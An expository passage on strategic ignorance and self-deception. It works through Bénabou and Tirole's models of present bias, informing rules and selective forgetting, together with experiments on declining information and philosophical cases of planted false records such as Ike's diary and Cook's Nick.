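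Confidence has two opposing effects on self-handicapping. A more confident person has more to lose from bad news but is also less likely to receive it, so they may not be willing to sacrifice much to avoid it. When handicapping requires little sacrifice, as is often the case in experiments, Bénabou and Tirole expect the first effect to be stronger. They acknowledge that their model leaves out the desire to keep up appearances. People seem to handicap themselves more in public, where a ready excuse also protects their reputation.

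### Committing to a rule for what the later self hears

The earlier self can often do better by garbling the truth than by revealing all or none of it, the only options considered so far. In the earlier example, the person's ability is 0.9 with probability 0.2 and 0.4 otherwise. Their later self idles if uninformed, so silence is worth 0. If the later self learns the truth, it works only when its ability is 0.9, so revealing the truth is worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2.

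Now suppose an examiner can measure ability and follows a fixed rule. If the person's ability is 0.9, the examiner always says "go". If it is 0.4, the examiner says "go" with probability 37.5 percent and "stop" otherwise. Of 1,000 people with these odds, 200 would have high ability and all of them would hear "go", as would 300 of the 800 with low ability. The average ability among these 500 people is (200 × 0.9 + 300 × 0.4) / 500 = 0.6, which is just enough to make the later self willing to work.

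| What the later self hears | Its estimate of its ability | When it works | Value to the earlier self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | Never | 0 |
| The full truth | 0.9 or 0.4 | When ability is 0.9 | 1.2 |
| "Go" or "stop" under the rule | 0.6 or 0.4 | After "go" | 1.5 |

The later self knows the rule and draws the correct conclusion from each message. At exactly 0.6 it would be indifferent between working and idling, so the table assumes the later self works in that case. A rule with a probability slightly below 37.5 percent would remove the tie with almost no loss.

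No rule can make the later self more optimistic on average, because its possible beliefs, weighted by how likely they are, must average to the initial belief. Economists call this Bayes plausibility. Before hearing the message, the person gives high ability a probability of 0.2. After "go" this rises to 0.4, and after "stop" it falls to 0. The two messages are equally likely, so the average is still 0.2. In symbols, if a rule leads to belief μ with probability τ(μ), and the initial belief is μ₀, then Σ τ(μ) × μ = μ₀. *Acquiring irrelevant information as a commitment* (Kitano and Yanagita, 2026) draws on a 2011 result by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow that also gives the converse, which is that if a set of beliefs has a weighted average equal to the initial belief, some rule will produce it.

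This requirement limits the earlier self to a payoff of 1.5. The later self works only if it estimates its ability at 0.6 or more. People with high ability raise the average among those told "go", but only enough for the examiner to include 300 of the 800 people with low ability. If the examiner said "go" to any more, the average would fall below 0.6 and no one would work. The remaining 500 stay idle, which leaves the earlier self's payoff 0.5 below the binding payoff of 2.0.

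The earlier self must also give up control of the rule before it learns its ability. An earlier self that learned its ability was 0.4 would still value the work at 1, so it would want to send "go" every time. A later self that knew this would ignore the message and idle, and the value would fall back to 0. An independent examiner solves the problem, provided that nobody can persuade the examiner to depart from the rule.

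### Where to put the pass mark

The examiner had to randomise only because ability had just two levels. When ability or risk varies continuously, a cutoff is enough. Mariotti and colleagues prove this for warnings about harmful consumption. They assume that the adviser knows each person's risk, commits to a rule, and has the same preferences as the person does before consuming anything. Whatever the distribution of risks, warning everyone above a certain level of risk and nobody below it works at least as well as any other rule.

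The reason is that, among rules that warn the same share of people, the one that warns those at greatest risk prevents the most harm. It also makes the warning as alarming as possible, since everyone who receives it knows they are in a high-risk group. In the numerical example, the risk is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The ideal cutoff is 1/2, above which consuming on both days does more harm than good. People who hear the warning put their average risk at 3/4, which is above the 2/3 threshold for abstaining, so they abstain. The rule is worth 0.375 to today's self, compared with 0.333 for full information and 0 for silence. Full information does worse because people who learn that their risk is, say, 0.6 go on consuming.

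The same reasoning applies to the project example. Suppose that any ability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. An examiner sets the pass mark at 0.3, where the earlier self would want it, and reveals only whether the person has passed. Those who pass have an average ability of 0.65, so they work. The earlier self values this truthful but coarse report at 2.45, compared with 2.0 for full knowledge. Forcing the later self to work regardless of ability is also worth only 2.0, because it makes people with very low ability work too.

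A stronger bias makes the ideal cutoff unworkable. If β were 0.4, the later self would work only if it estimated its ability at 0.75 or more, and passing at a cutoff of 0.3 would not persuade it. The examiner would have to raise the pass mark to 0.5, which brings the average ability among those who pass up to 0.75. The value then falls to 2.25. People with abilities between 0.3 and 0.5 now fail and stay idle, although their earlier selves would have wanted them to work. Mariotti and colleagues describe such people as sacrificed, because warning or encouraging them too would destroy the message's effect on everyone else. They suggest this may be why warnings about alcohol work best when aimed at pregnant women, even though many other people should drink less.

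When people differ in self-control, the best warning may have three levels, like a traffic light. A red warning stops everyone, and a yellow one stops only those with more self-control. If the two groups are very different, the adviser can give each the warning that would be best for it alone. If they are more alike, the adviser may have to help one group in a way that leaves the other worse off.

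A cutoff can also serve someone else's interests. Mariotti and colleagues show that a lobbyist who wants to maximise consumption would also use a cutoff, but would set it so that as few people as possible abstain. A policymaker who didn't know about present bias might mistake a label with this cutoff for a health measure. A person who relies on someone else's pass mark or warning therefore needs to know who chose the cutoff and why.

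### When the later self can look for itself

The later self often has a reason to undo these arrangements. In the example with 1,000 people, a later self that hears "go" expects to gain nothing from working, because at an ability of 0.6 the discounted payoff equals the effort. If it could see the examiner's notes, it would work only if its ability was 0.9. It gives that a probability of 0.4, and working would then be worth 1.5 to it, so seeing the notes is worth 0.6. Good's theorem applies to this later self because it has no further self to manage. Strategic ignorance in the project example therefore needs some protection, such as an examiner who destroys the marks.

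Kitano and Yanagita examine what an earlier self should do if it can't prevent the later one from learning more. Their example is a voter who wants to judge a candidate only by policy but expects to care about scandals too on election day. The voter can adjust their news feed, but an algorithm may show their later self other stories that they can't predict, so they choose the feed that does best in the worst case. Kitano and Yanagita prove that blocking all news about scandals can be a mistake.

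Suppose candidates are good or bad on policy and clean or involved in a scandal, with all four combinations equally likely. The current voter values approving a candidate with a good policy at 1, approving one with a bad policy at −1, and rejecting any candidate at 0. On election day, the voter adds 2 to the value of approving a candidate who is clean and subtracts 3 if there is a scandal.

| Candidate | Value of approval to the current voter | Value of approval on election day |
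|---|---|---|
| Good policy, clean | 1 | 3 |
| Good policy, scandal | 1 | −2 |
| Bad policy, clean | −1 | 1 |
| Bad policy, scandal | −1 | −4 |

If the voter learns nothing in advance, a badly chosen story can do harm. Suppose the story reveals only that the candidate is either good and clean or bad and scandalous. The average value on election day is then (3 − 4) / 2 = −0.5, so the voter rejects even the good, clean candidate. If other stories fully identify the other two kinds of candidate, the voter approves only the clean candidate with the bad policy. The current voter's expected payoff is then −0.25, and even more damaging combinations are possible.

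Suppose the voter learns in advance only whether there is a scandal. They will approve a clean candidate whatever else they hear, since approval is worth either 3 or 1 on election day, and they will reject a candidate with a scandal for the same reason. Learning this irrelevant fact early therefore prevents later news from changing their decision. Half of the candidates they approve have good policies, so the current voter expects 0, which is better than −0.25.

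The voter gives up a lot for this protection. If they could learn about policy and were sure to hear nothing else, they would approve exactly the candidates with good policies and expect a payoff of 0.5. Learning only about scandals is sensible for someone who fears the worst possible leak, but it leaves them unable to judge candidates by policy. When the later self cares less about scandals, Kitano and Yanagita find that a feed can provide protection and still convey something about policy.

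Much also depends on whether a later self who receives no signal stays uninformed. In a companion paper, *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion*, Kitano and Yanagita (2026) assume that someone who receives no signal has nothing to check or follow up, and so learns nothing more. They concede that this may not fit a person who only adjusts a news feed. The assumption fits better if the person leaves social media altogether.

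### What people do when they can decline information

All of these results are theoretical. People do turn down free information, but often for other reasons. Thunström, Nordström and colleagues (2013), in *Strategic Self-Ignorance*, invited 148 people in the Stockholm area to lunch and offered them a choice of two meals. The participants knew that one meal had 900 calories and the other 490, but not which was which. After they had chosen, the experimenters told a control group which meal had more calories. The other 93 people could pick up either a sheet with this information or a blank one. Everyone could then change their meal.

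Of those 93 people, 54 (58 percent) took the blank sheet. The experimenters weighed the leftovers to calculate how much people had eaten. The most informative comparison is among people who had first chosen the chicken, the 900-calorie meal. Those who could decline the information ate 676 calories on average, and those in the control group ate 558, which suggests that the chance to remain ignorant led people to eat more. Within the group that had a choice, people who declined ate 798 calories and people who looked ate 546. This difference is harder to interpret because people who decline such information may differ in other ways.

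In Carrillo and Mariotti's model, a person avoids information to resist temptation. The diners in Thunström and colleagues' experiment avoided it and then indulged more, which the researchers explain by guilt. In their model, people feel guilty about eating more than they had once planned to, but less so if they don't know that the meal is fattening. Ignorance then benefits the person eating and harms their later self, the reverse of what it does when used for self-discipline. The experiment therefore does not confirm the self-discipline model, and the 58 percent who avoided the information should not be taken as the share of people who use ignorance to control themselves.

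Its support for the guilt model is also limited. Thunström and colleagues estimated each person's β from questions about hypothetical payments, and the average was close to 1, the value that indicates no present bias. As the model predicts, people with more present bias were more likely to decline the information, but this relationship appeared only after the researchers removed five extreme values. They also did not measure guilt directly.

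*More effort with less pay* (Huck, Szech and Wenner, 2025) is a closer test of self-discipline because it checks whether ignorance makes people work harder. Participants spent an hour typing 60-character strings backwards for either €1 or €0.10 per correct string, with equal probability. Some learned their rate before starting, some had to work without knowing it, and some could choose. About a third of those with a choice preferred not to know. People who worked without knowing their rate did better than those who knew it, even when the experimenters had imposed the ignorance, so the difference can't be only that harder workers choose not to know.

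So far this agrees with Bénabou and Tirole's theory, since bad news about pay might discourage people on the low rate. But the theory also implies that people who don't know their rate should work as if they were earning the average of €0.55. Huck and colleagues therefore paid another group a known rate of €0.55 per string. This group did significantly worse than the people who didn't know their rate. People who knew their rate had to be paid €0.80 per string to perform similarly to the uninformed group.

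Huck and colleagues conclude that the uninformed workers were too optimistic about their pay. The researchers think pressure may also have held back people who knew they were earning €1, because several participants said they had declined the information to avoid feeling pressured. On this account, ignorance improved motivation, but the workers' beliefs did not obey Bayes plausibility. They seem to have worked as though the high rate were more likely, although nobody had lied to them about the odds.

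## Planting a false record and being taken in by it

A planted record is false evidence that an earlier self leaves for a later one to rely on. Unlike an honest rule for informing the later self, it can make that self more optimistic on average. In the example where ability is 0.9 with probability 0.2 and 0.4 otherwise, the best honest rule was worth 1.5 to the earlier self. Suppose instead that the earlier self learns its ability, writes "0.9" in a notebook regardless of the truth, and then forgets the real figure. The later self always works if it believes the entry, so the earlier self gets 2.0, as much as it would get by forcing the later self to work.

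This works only if the later self trusts the record. If it remembers that it would have written "0.9" in any case, it idles and the earlier self gets nothing. A one-in-four chance of remembering lowers the expected value to 1.5, no better than the honest rule. If the chance is above 40 percent, the earlier self does better writing down the truth, which is worth 1.2.

### How the diary plan works and where it breaks

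Suppose the diary keeper wants to miss a meeting on 14 June, so in March they enter it under 21 June. By the 14th they have forgotten both the real date and the trick, so they see a blank page and stay at home. On the 21st they turn up for the meeting, which they have already missed, as planned.

The earlier self has to know the true date, because someone who was mistaken about it might write down the right one by accident. It also has to predict what the later self will do with the entry. The false date has to fall after the true one, because a date a week too early would send the later self to an empty room on 7 June, with a week left to find out when the meeting really was.

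Next, the later self has to consult the record and believe it. People trust their diaries because they normally fill them in honestly, so a person who discovers one false entry may stop trusting the rest. The later self must also not see anything that contradicts the entry. The earlier self can delete the invitation, but it can't remove the organiser's reminder or the calendar on the office wall. A friend who says "see you on the fourteenth" can unknowingly ruin the plan, and if the earlier self asks the friend to keep quiet, the friend will know there is something to hide.

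The forgetting is harder to arrange, because the later self has to forget both the real date and the faking before 14 June, and nobody can forget on command. If it remembers only the faking, it knows that 21 June is wrong and can ring the organiser. If it remembers only the real date, it notices that the diary doesn't match its memory and checks. Writing a deliberately false entry is also unusual, which may make it easier to remember than an ordinary appointment.

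A false record may sometimes work as long as the memory of planting it doesn't come to mind at the wrong moment. *Real self-deception* (Mele, 1997) considers a woman who sets her watch a few minutes fast so that she will be punctual. Weeks later someone asks her the time and she reads out "11:10". She says that the watch is fast only when they ask whether it is accurate. Perhaps she didn't think of the adjustment when she looked, or perhaps she has a policy of acting as if the watch were right without believing it. The diary, though, has to mislead its owner for the whole of 14 June, much longer than a glance at a watch.

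Finally, the later self has to act on the entry as the earlier self expected. Even if it doesn't remember the trick, it may suspect one, and economists use probabilistic models of memory to work out how much it should then discount the record. In a reply to Mele, Ainslie remarks that people are much less able to manipulate the information they have at another time than to defraud someone else. The diary case shows why, since the later self, unlike a stranger, was there when the entry was written and may remember the trick.

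### Three variants

In Mele's own example, a forgetful prankster named Ike plants a false record as a joke. Ike is good at imitating handwriting and has fooled his friends by secretly making false entries in their diaries. One day he decides to fool himself and writes in his own diary, "I was particularly brilliant in class today," knowing that this is false and counting on forgetting it. Weeks later he reads the sentence and believes it. Mele argues that Ike deceives himself just as intentionally as he deceived his friends. Ike's plan is easier than the diary keeper's, since nobody is likely to bring up how he did in class on a particular day, and "brilliant" is too vague to check.

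The official who forges her diary to cover up illegal conduct has a more serious purpose. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, investigators look into her activities a year later. By then she has forgotten her tampering, and the forged entries and emails convince her that she wasn't involved. She destroyed the conflicting records, but she can't destroy her colleagues' memories, and people compare accounts during an investigation. It is also hard to believe that she would forget the crimes themselves within a year.

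*Can You Succeed in Intentionally Deceiving Yourself?* (Scott-Kakures, 2012) describes a case in which the forgetting is more credible. Sammy is a mathematician who has no friends, lovers or hobbies and doesn't miss them. He expects his talent to fade with age, and early-onset Alzheimer's disease runs in his family. He thinks that once he can no longer enjoy mathematics, he might enjoy looking back on a life full of people. He fills notebooks with invented friendships, love affairs and travels, and offers money to people on social media who will send him matching letters and photographs. A trustee is to deliver boxes of this material when Sammy is likely to believe it. Years later, in a care home, he opens them and is delighted by the life he believes he has led. Unlike the diary keeper, Sammy wants to change what his later self will enjoy and doesn't mind what it does.

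After planting the record, each of these people relies on something that works without their attention, such as ordinary forgetting or a disease. The philosopher Mark Johnston calls this an "autonomous means". The means has to be autonomous because a person who supervised the deception until the end would never be taken in.

### Two paradoxes of self-deception

Philosophers became interested in such cases because they seem to solve two puzzles about deceiving oneself. When one person deceives another, the deceiver typically knows the truth and intentionally gets the victim to believe something false. If deceiving oneself works the same way, one person has to be both deceiver and victim.

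The static paradox concerns that person's state of mind. As deceiver, the diary keeper believes the meeting is on 14 June, and as victim they believe it is on 21 June. It seems that nobody can consciously believe both at once. The dynamic paradox concerns the process. The deceiver has to know what they are doing to carry out a trick, but a victim who knows about the trick won't fall for it. Lynch (2009), in *Prospects for an Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, applies this reasoning to particular methods. Someone who knowingly distorts the evidence or invents bad arguments shouldn't be convinced by the result, because they know it is flawed.

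Both paradoxes assume that a person deceives themselves and is deceived at the same time. In the diary case, the two are months apart. In March the person believes one date, and in June they believe another, but they never believe both at once. They know about the trick in March, but they no longer know about it by June, when they have to fall for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this solution to Sorensen's *Self-deception and scattered events* (1985) and to later work by José Luis Bermúdez.

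The same gap in time can occur when one person deceives another. Lynch mentions a man who posts a deceptive letter and dies before it arrives. The recipient is deceived when the deceiver no longer believes anything, so deception does not require the deceiver's and the recipient's beliefs to exist at the same time. Lynch also observes that when someone sets out to deceive a future self, the obstacle is knowing what they did rather than knowing what they are doing. Spreading the act over time therefore removes the static paradox completely but turns the dynamic one into a practical problem about memory.

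Bermúdez (1997), in *Defending intentionalist accounts of self-deception*, argues that neither paradox is as serious as it looks, even without a gap in time. A person can intend to acquire a belief whether or not it is true, without first thinking it false. They may even remember setting out to acquire it, if they also think the evidence turned out so overwhelming that they would have believed it anyway. Several other philosophers hold that this last combination is impossible.

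### Does the later self have to forget?

Bernard Williams argued that nobody can believe something just by deciding to. He thought this limit follows from what belief is, whereas our inability to blush at will is just a fact about human bodies. To believe something is to take it to be true. If I could acquire a belief at will, I could do so whether it was true or not, and I would know this. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a course handout on the argument, distinguishes a version about the moment before the decision from one about the time afterwards. The second version, which bears on planted records, says that I can't still hold a belief on the same basis if I know I acquired it regardless of its truth.

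Williams allowed that people can deliberately acquire beliefs indirectly. But according to Cook (1987), in *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception*, he thought such projects were deeply irrational and needed self-deception to succeed. Cook finds the same thesis in Elster and David Pears. Elster held that nobody can believe something while also believing that this belief stems from a decision to believe it. Pears held that at some stage people must become unable to recognize their motive for what they are doing.

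The diary keeper's case seems to confirm this. If they remember in June why the entry is there, they stop believing it. Cook nevertheless thinks the thesis is false and offers a counterexample.

Nick is a bright and very ambitious biology student at a small fundamentalist college. He has been a creationist all his life, and he realises he has little chance of a career in biology while he remains one. He could hide his views, but he doesn't want to live as a hypocrite. He decides the best solution is to believe in evolution, although he thinks it is false.

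This won't be easy, because Nick regards scripture, taken literally, as the final authority on disputed questions. But he knows from psychology that people's beliefs drift into line with their behaviour, and that they pick up the opinions of those they admire and spend time with. He also knows that what a person counts as evidence depends largely on the theory they start from, and that habits of attention and interpretation can change with practice. So he goes to Harvard for graduate training, expecting that his teachers' prestige, social pressure and the constant need to use evolutionary theory in classes and exams will eventually convert him.

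Six years later he has a doctorate and believes in evolution. He remembers the whole plan, including his hope that Harvard would seduce him into believing what he then thought false. He smiles at "the benighted bumpkin he was", who couldn't see that the evidence for evolution was strong.

Cook considers whether Nick has forgotten something, such as that scripture is the final authority. Nick remembers believing this, but now thinks he was wrong. He also remembers the evidence that once convinced him, but now thinks it weak and attributes his old belief to ignorance, social pressure and too much trust in his parents and teachers. The younger Nick would have explained the older one's belief in much the same way, as the product of prestige, pressure and slanted habits of attention. Each can explain away the other's belief and standards of evidence, and Cook calls this mutual protection "epistemic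 insulation". It lets the older Nick remember the plan without doubting the belief it produced.

Pascal's advice to unbelievers follows the same method. In his wager, Pascal argued that it is prudent to bet on God's existence. He advised readers who accept the argument but still can't believe to live as believers do, by going to mass and keeping their company. Like Nick, such a reader has a practical motive, and relies on habit and company to produce the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an atheist who follows such a plan and later remembers it. She may conclude that God's grace led her to the truth even by this misguided path. Because her new belief explains her old motive favourably, remembering the plan doesn't weaken her faith. She is in the position that Bermúdez described, but has a different reason for thinking that her plan happened to lead her to the truth.

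### Why the diary keeper can't copy Nick

If Nick's story is possible, it refutes Elster's version of the thesis, at least on one reading, because Nick believes in evolution and knows that his own decision caused this belief. A defender of Elster could answer that the decision only took Nick to Harvard, where the evidence convinced him. The older Nick sees it that way too. But the thesis would then allow people to know that a decision caused their belief, and would rule out only their thinking that the belief has no other basis. The handout's version of Williams's argument also supports only this weaker claim, since it applies only if the person still holds the belief on the same basis. Nick doesn't, because he now has what he regards as good evidence. Cook's example therefore doesn't weaken the case against simply deciding to believe, but it does show that a roundabout plan can succeed without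 any forgetting.

Someone who has the wrong date for a meeting can't protect that belief in Nick's way. Their only reason to think the meeting is on 21 June is the entry, and if they remember inventing it, they have no reason left. To keep the belief, they would need either standards by which an entry they remember inventing still counts as evidence, or other evidence for the 21st, but the organiser, the invitation and the other attendees all point to the 14th.

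Cook, following the philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine, points out that a person can hold on to any belief if they are willing and able to change enough of their other beliefs. The diary keeper might come to believe that some higher power guided their pen to the right date. But Nick needed six years among people who already had the standards he wanted, and no graduate school teaches people to think this way about diaries. Cook also replies to the objection that nobody would accept so much disruption for one belief. He says the disruption varies from case to case, and people can keep separate standards for separate subjects, as when they demand stronger proof of an accusation against a friend. It is hard to see how anyone could keep a separate standard for a single appointment and still use a diary.

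Unlike the diary keeper, Nick has a supply of apparent evidence that wasn't forged as part of the plan. This difference doesn't depend on evolution being true. Cook thinks that an evolutionary biologist with a strong enough motive could become a creationist by the same method, which is plausible because false beliefs can also have teachers and communities. The later self has to forget the plan whenever remembering it would discredit the only evidence it has.

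If the only support for a belief about one's own ability is a false "0.9" in a notebook, the person has to forget writing it. But someone who deliberately acts with confidence, seeks out encouraging colleagues and learns to see old failures as bad luck might reach the same high estimate and still remember how they did it. This would take much longer than writing down a number, and the person couldn't be sure in advance what estimate they would reach.

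### Whether a planted record is self-deception

Most of what people call self-deception is unplanned, unlike Ike's diary. Mele's typical case is a husband who believes that his wife is faithful despite strong evidence of an affair. His wish that she be faithful affects which facts he notices and how he interprets them. Mele holds that a person is self-deceived if a motive leads them to treat the evidence in a biased way and they end up with a false belief that the evidence they possess counts against. He accepts that Ike deceives himself, since to deceive can mean to cause someone to believe what is false. But he thinks that such consciously planned cases are very different from ordinary self-deception.

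Others would not call these cases self-deception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levy objects that many of these drawn-out cases lack the opacity, indirection and tension of ordinary self-deception. The husband has to keep pushing a suspicion away, whereas Ike reads his diary and is pleased. Scott-Kakures reports that Brian McLaughlin similarly calls such cases "self-induced deception" because the person's evidence supports the belief, as Sammy's boxes of letters do. One could reply that this only shows Sammy deceived himself well, since the victims of skilful liars usually have good evidence too.

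Audi (1997), in *Self-deception vs. self-caused deception*, uses a different criterion: the person's state of mind, regardless of how they got into it. In his view, self-deceived people sincerely say one thing while at some level knowing better. He thinks a perfect replica of a self-deceived person would be self-deceived from the moment it was created, even though it had no history. By this criterion the diarist is not self-deceived, because a replica of Ike with the diary in his hand would just have a false belief and a good reason for it.

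Scott-Kakures goes further and denies that people like Sammy intentionally deceive themselves. He compares Sammy with Iago, who gets Othello to believe that Desdemona is unfaithful. Iago's plan works only because Othello is honestly trying to find out whether she is. Othello unintentionally misleads himself when he draws the wrong conclusion from the evidence Iago has arranged. The young Sammy is like Iago, and the old Sammy is like Othello. The old Sammy opens the boxes because he wants to know what is in them, and his younger self's intention no longer guides his thinking. Scott-Kakures concludes that Sammy intentionally creates conditions in which he will later deceive himself unintentionally.

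He supports this with an example of Mele's. Ann will receive $10,000 if she offends Bob unintentionally. She knows that she is curt on the telephone when she is busy, so she buries herself in work and waits for him to call. If he takes offence, her plan has succeeded, but during the call she was only trying to get back to work. The comparison is persuasive about the old man's state of mind. But Scott-Kakures agrees that if the two Sammys were different people, the young one would be deceiving the old one intentionally. His conclusion depends on not counting them as two agents, which he refuses to do because he thinks it would turn the case into one person deceiving another.

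Much of this dispute is about the word "self-deception", and there is little reason to expect the word to settle it. Lynch borrows T. S. Champlin's comparison with teaching oneself. Teaching someone else means passing on knowledge one already has, but people who teach themselves a language start without that knowledge and learn it unaided. Similarly, people who deceive themselves in the everyday sense needn't do to themselves what a liar does to a victim.

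Ike and the diary keeper know the truth, fake the evidence and wait for their later selves to believe it. This is ordinary deception, except that one person is both deceiver and deceived. Unlike the jealous or frightened people in the usual examples, the later self hasn't distorted any evidence to suit its wishes. The diary keeper who stays at home on 14 June has drawn a reasonable conclusion from a normally reliable diary. Anything irrational or blameworthy here is more likely to lie in what the earlier self did in March.

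## Forgetting bad news when the later self knows it forgets

Forgetting something unwelcome is easier than forging a record, because it requires no false evidence. But people often know that they forget selectively. Someone who can't remember any bad reviews may wonder whether they never got any or just forgot them. Bénabou and Tirole modeled this doubt as a game in which the earlier self can suppress bad news and the later self knows that the earlier self had a motive to do so.

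### How the game works

At date 0, the person either hears nothing, which happens with probability q and means their ability is high, or receives bad news that it is low. The earlier self then chooses λ, the chance that the later self will remember any bad news at date 1. People have a natural rate of recall, and moving λ away from it may itself reduce their utility. They can lose memories but can't invent them, so a later self that remembers bad news can rely on it.

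The earlier self can use ordinary methods to make bad news easier to forget, without having the power to erase a memory. Bénabou and Tirole list lingering over praise, tearing up a former lover's picture, and hunting for reasons why a critic has poor taste. A quarrel can also help, by distracting a person from the details of a criticism. In their less technical *Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation* (2001), Bénabou and Tirole suggest that people misremember past feelings most easily and their own significant actions least easily, because actions leave more traces. The later self may remember the method without seeing its purpose. A man may recall drinking heavily one evening but not how much he had wanted a drink anyway, so he can't tell whether he drank to forget.

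A later self that remembers no bad news has to ask how likely it is that there was none. This probability is the reliability of a blank memory, r:

r = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − λ))

In the project example, suppose again that ability is 0.9 with probability 0.2 and 0.4 otherwise. Of 1,000 such people, 200 have no bad news to remember. If the other 800 forget theirs half the time, 400 of them will also have a blank memory. A blank memory then has a reliability of 200/600, or one third, and the later self puts its ability at about 0.57, slightly below the 0.6 at which it would work.

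| Chance of remembering bad news (λ) | Reliability of a blank memory (r) | Estimated ability after a blank | Does the later self work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 0.625 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Indifferent |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.57 | No |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | No |

The later self doesn't observe λ, but it can work out what the earlier self would have chosen. In equilibrium, the earlier self chooses its best λ given how much the later self trusts a blank memory, and the later self trusts a blank memory exactly as much as that λ justifies.

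### The best lie to a credulous later self

If the later self believed whatever it was told, any estimate above 0.6 would get it to work on the example project, so the size of the lie would hardly matter. The size matters in Bénabou and Tirole's model because the cost of effort varies and the earlier self doesn't know it in advance.

For a person with ability 0.4, the project is worth 4 on average, so the earlier self wants the work done whenever it costs less than 4. The later self gives the payoff half weight (β = 1/2), so if it knew the truth, it would work only at costs below 2. If it thought its ability was 0.8, it would work at costs below 4, as the earlier self wants. The ideal lie therefore multiplies true ability by 1/β, which cancels the later self's bias.

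A bigger lie does harm, because a later self that believed a false "0.9" would also work at costs between 4 and 4.5, when even the earlier self would prefer it to rest. If true ability is above 0.5, no lie is big enough, because the ideal estimate would be a chance of success greater than 1.

Sometimes the earlier self would rather forget good news, because confidence can also make the later self work less. A student who only needs to pass an exam may stop revising if they feel sure of passing, so it can help them to put their earlier good grades down to luck. Bénabou and Tirole use this case to explain what psychologists call defensive pessimism.

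### When forgetting costs nothing

Suppose the later self is fully suspicious, the cost of effort is again 3, and forgetting has no cost. An earlier self that learns its ability is 0.4 still values the work at 1, so it will always suppress the bad news if the later self would work after a blank memory. But then the later self's memory is blank whatever the earlier self learned, so it idles as it would if uninformed.

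Honesty is not an equilibrium here. If the person always remembered bad news, a blank memory would fully convince the later self that there had been none, so the earlier self would take advantage by forgetting it. Remembering bad news 62.5 percent of the time would reproduce the examiner's rule, but it isn't an equilibrium either, because an earlier self who has received bad news has no reason to limit forgetting to 37.5 percent of the time.

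| Arrangement | When the later self works | Value to the earlier self |
|---|---|---|
| Free forgetting, suspicious later self | Never | 0 |
| Bad news always remembered | When ability is 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Rule fixed in advance | After "go" | 1.5 |
| Free forgetting, credulous later self | Always | 2.0 |

The freedom to forget therefore leaves this person 1.2 worse off. As Bénabou and Tirole put it, each temporary self optimises and updates its beliefs correctly, but the series of selves that makes up the person does neither.

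The person would be better off if forgetting were hard. Suppose suppressing the news takes immediate effort at date 0. Getting the later self to work has a benefit of 1, but the earlier self counts it as 0.5 because it lies in the future. If the effort exceeds 0.5, the earlier self doesn't suppress the news, the later self can trust a blank memory, and the value returns to 1.2. If the effort is 0.25, the person suppresses 37.5 percent of bad news, and the later self responds to a blank memory by working only half the time. The value is then 0.75, before subtracting the effort of forgetting.

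Real people probably fall somewhere between suspicious and credulous. Bénabou and Tirole represent this with a number π between 0 and 1, which scales down the later self's allowance for its own forgetting:

r = q / (q + π(1 − q)(1 − λ))

At π = 1 the later self is fully suspicious, and at π = 0 it takes every blank memory to mean there was no bad news. If the earlier self suppresses all bad news, λ is 0 and r is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8π). The later self works only if r is at least 0.4, which requires π to be at most 0.375. For the 1,000 people, this means the later self must reason as if at most 300 of the 800 with bad news had forgotten it. The earlier self then gets the full payoff of 2.0. If π is higher, the payoff falls to 0, so self-deception can fail even when the later self isn't perfectly rational.

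### How honesty and denial sustain themselves

When the cost of effort varies, the earlier self may stay honest even if forgetting is free. Suppose low ability in the example is 0.2 instead of 0.4, and the work costs 1.5 on an easy day and 4 on a hard day, with both equally likely. The later self knows which kind of day it is, but the earlier self has to decide what to forget before finding out.

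With an ability of 0.2, the project is worth 2 on average. The earlier self wants the work done on an easy day, for a gain of 0.5, but not on a hard day, when it would lose 2. A later self that remembers the bad news values the payoff at only 1, so it never does the work.

Suppose first that the person is in the habit of remembering bad news. A blank memory then means that ability is 0.9, and a later self that remembers no bad news works even on hard days. Forgetting bad news would gain 0.5 on an easy day and lose 2 on a hard one, an average loss of 0.75. The earlier self therefore wants the later self to remember, and the habit continues.

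Now suppose that the person always forgets bad news. The later self learns nothing from a blank memory, so it estimates its ability at the average, 0.34, and works only on easy days. Forgetting then gains 0.5 on easy days and does no harm on hard ones, because the later self's distrust of its memory prevents overconfidence. The habit of denial therefore continues in this case too.

There is also an equilibrium in between, where the person forgets about 4 percent of bad news. A later self that recalls no news then estimates its ability at exactly 0.8. This leaves it indifferent about working on hard days, and it works on them a quarter of the time. At that rate, the expected gain from forgetting equals the expected loss, so the earlier self is indifferent between forgetting and remembering.

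Bénabou and Tirole prove that, when forgetting has no cost, only honesty is possible if present bias is weak and only denial if it is strong. Between these ranges, all three equilibria exist, so two people with the same abilities and the same bias could have opposite habits. Because people must switch from honesty to denial at some point as bias increases, a small difference in bias, or in the cost of forgetting, can lead to a large difference in how much they remember.

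### The cost of self-distrust

A person in denial loses the benefit of both good and bad news. Someone with an ability of 0.9 has no bad news to forget, but their later self can't tell whether they never had any or forgot it. Bénabou and Tirole compare this person to a child who can't tell when they have really done well because their parents praise everything.

In the example with easy and hard days, denial gets people with low ability to work on easy days, for an average gain of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2 per person. But it also stops people with high ability from working on hard days, when the work would be worth 5 to them. The average loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.5, so denial is worse than honesty by 0.3. The comparison changes if hard days are less common.

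| Chance of an easy day | Value of honesty | Value of denial | Which habits can last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.95 | Both |
| 0.75 | 1.375 | 1.425 | Both |
| 0.9 | 1.45 | 1.71 | Only denial |

When half the days are hard, denial and honesty are both equilibria, so a person can be stuck in denial even though honesty would serve them better. When only a quarter are hard, an honest person would do slightly better in denial, though the later self always prefers honesty. The in-between equilibrium, in which the earlier self sometimes forgets bad news, is worse than honesty in both cases, because the earlier self gains nothing on balance from forgetting and the later self still distrusts good news.

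Bénabou and Tirole give a general condition for free forgetting when the cost of effort can take many values. Let φ(c) be the density of costs, which shows how common each cost is. Suppressing all bad news beats remembering it if

−d ln φ(c) / d ln c > (2 − β) / (1 − β)

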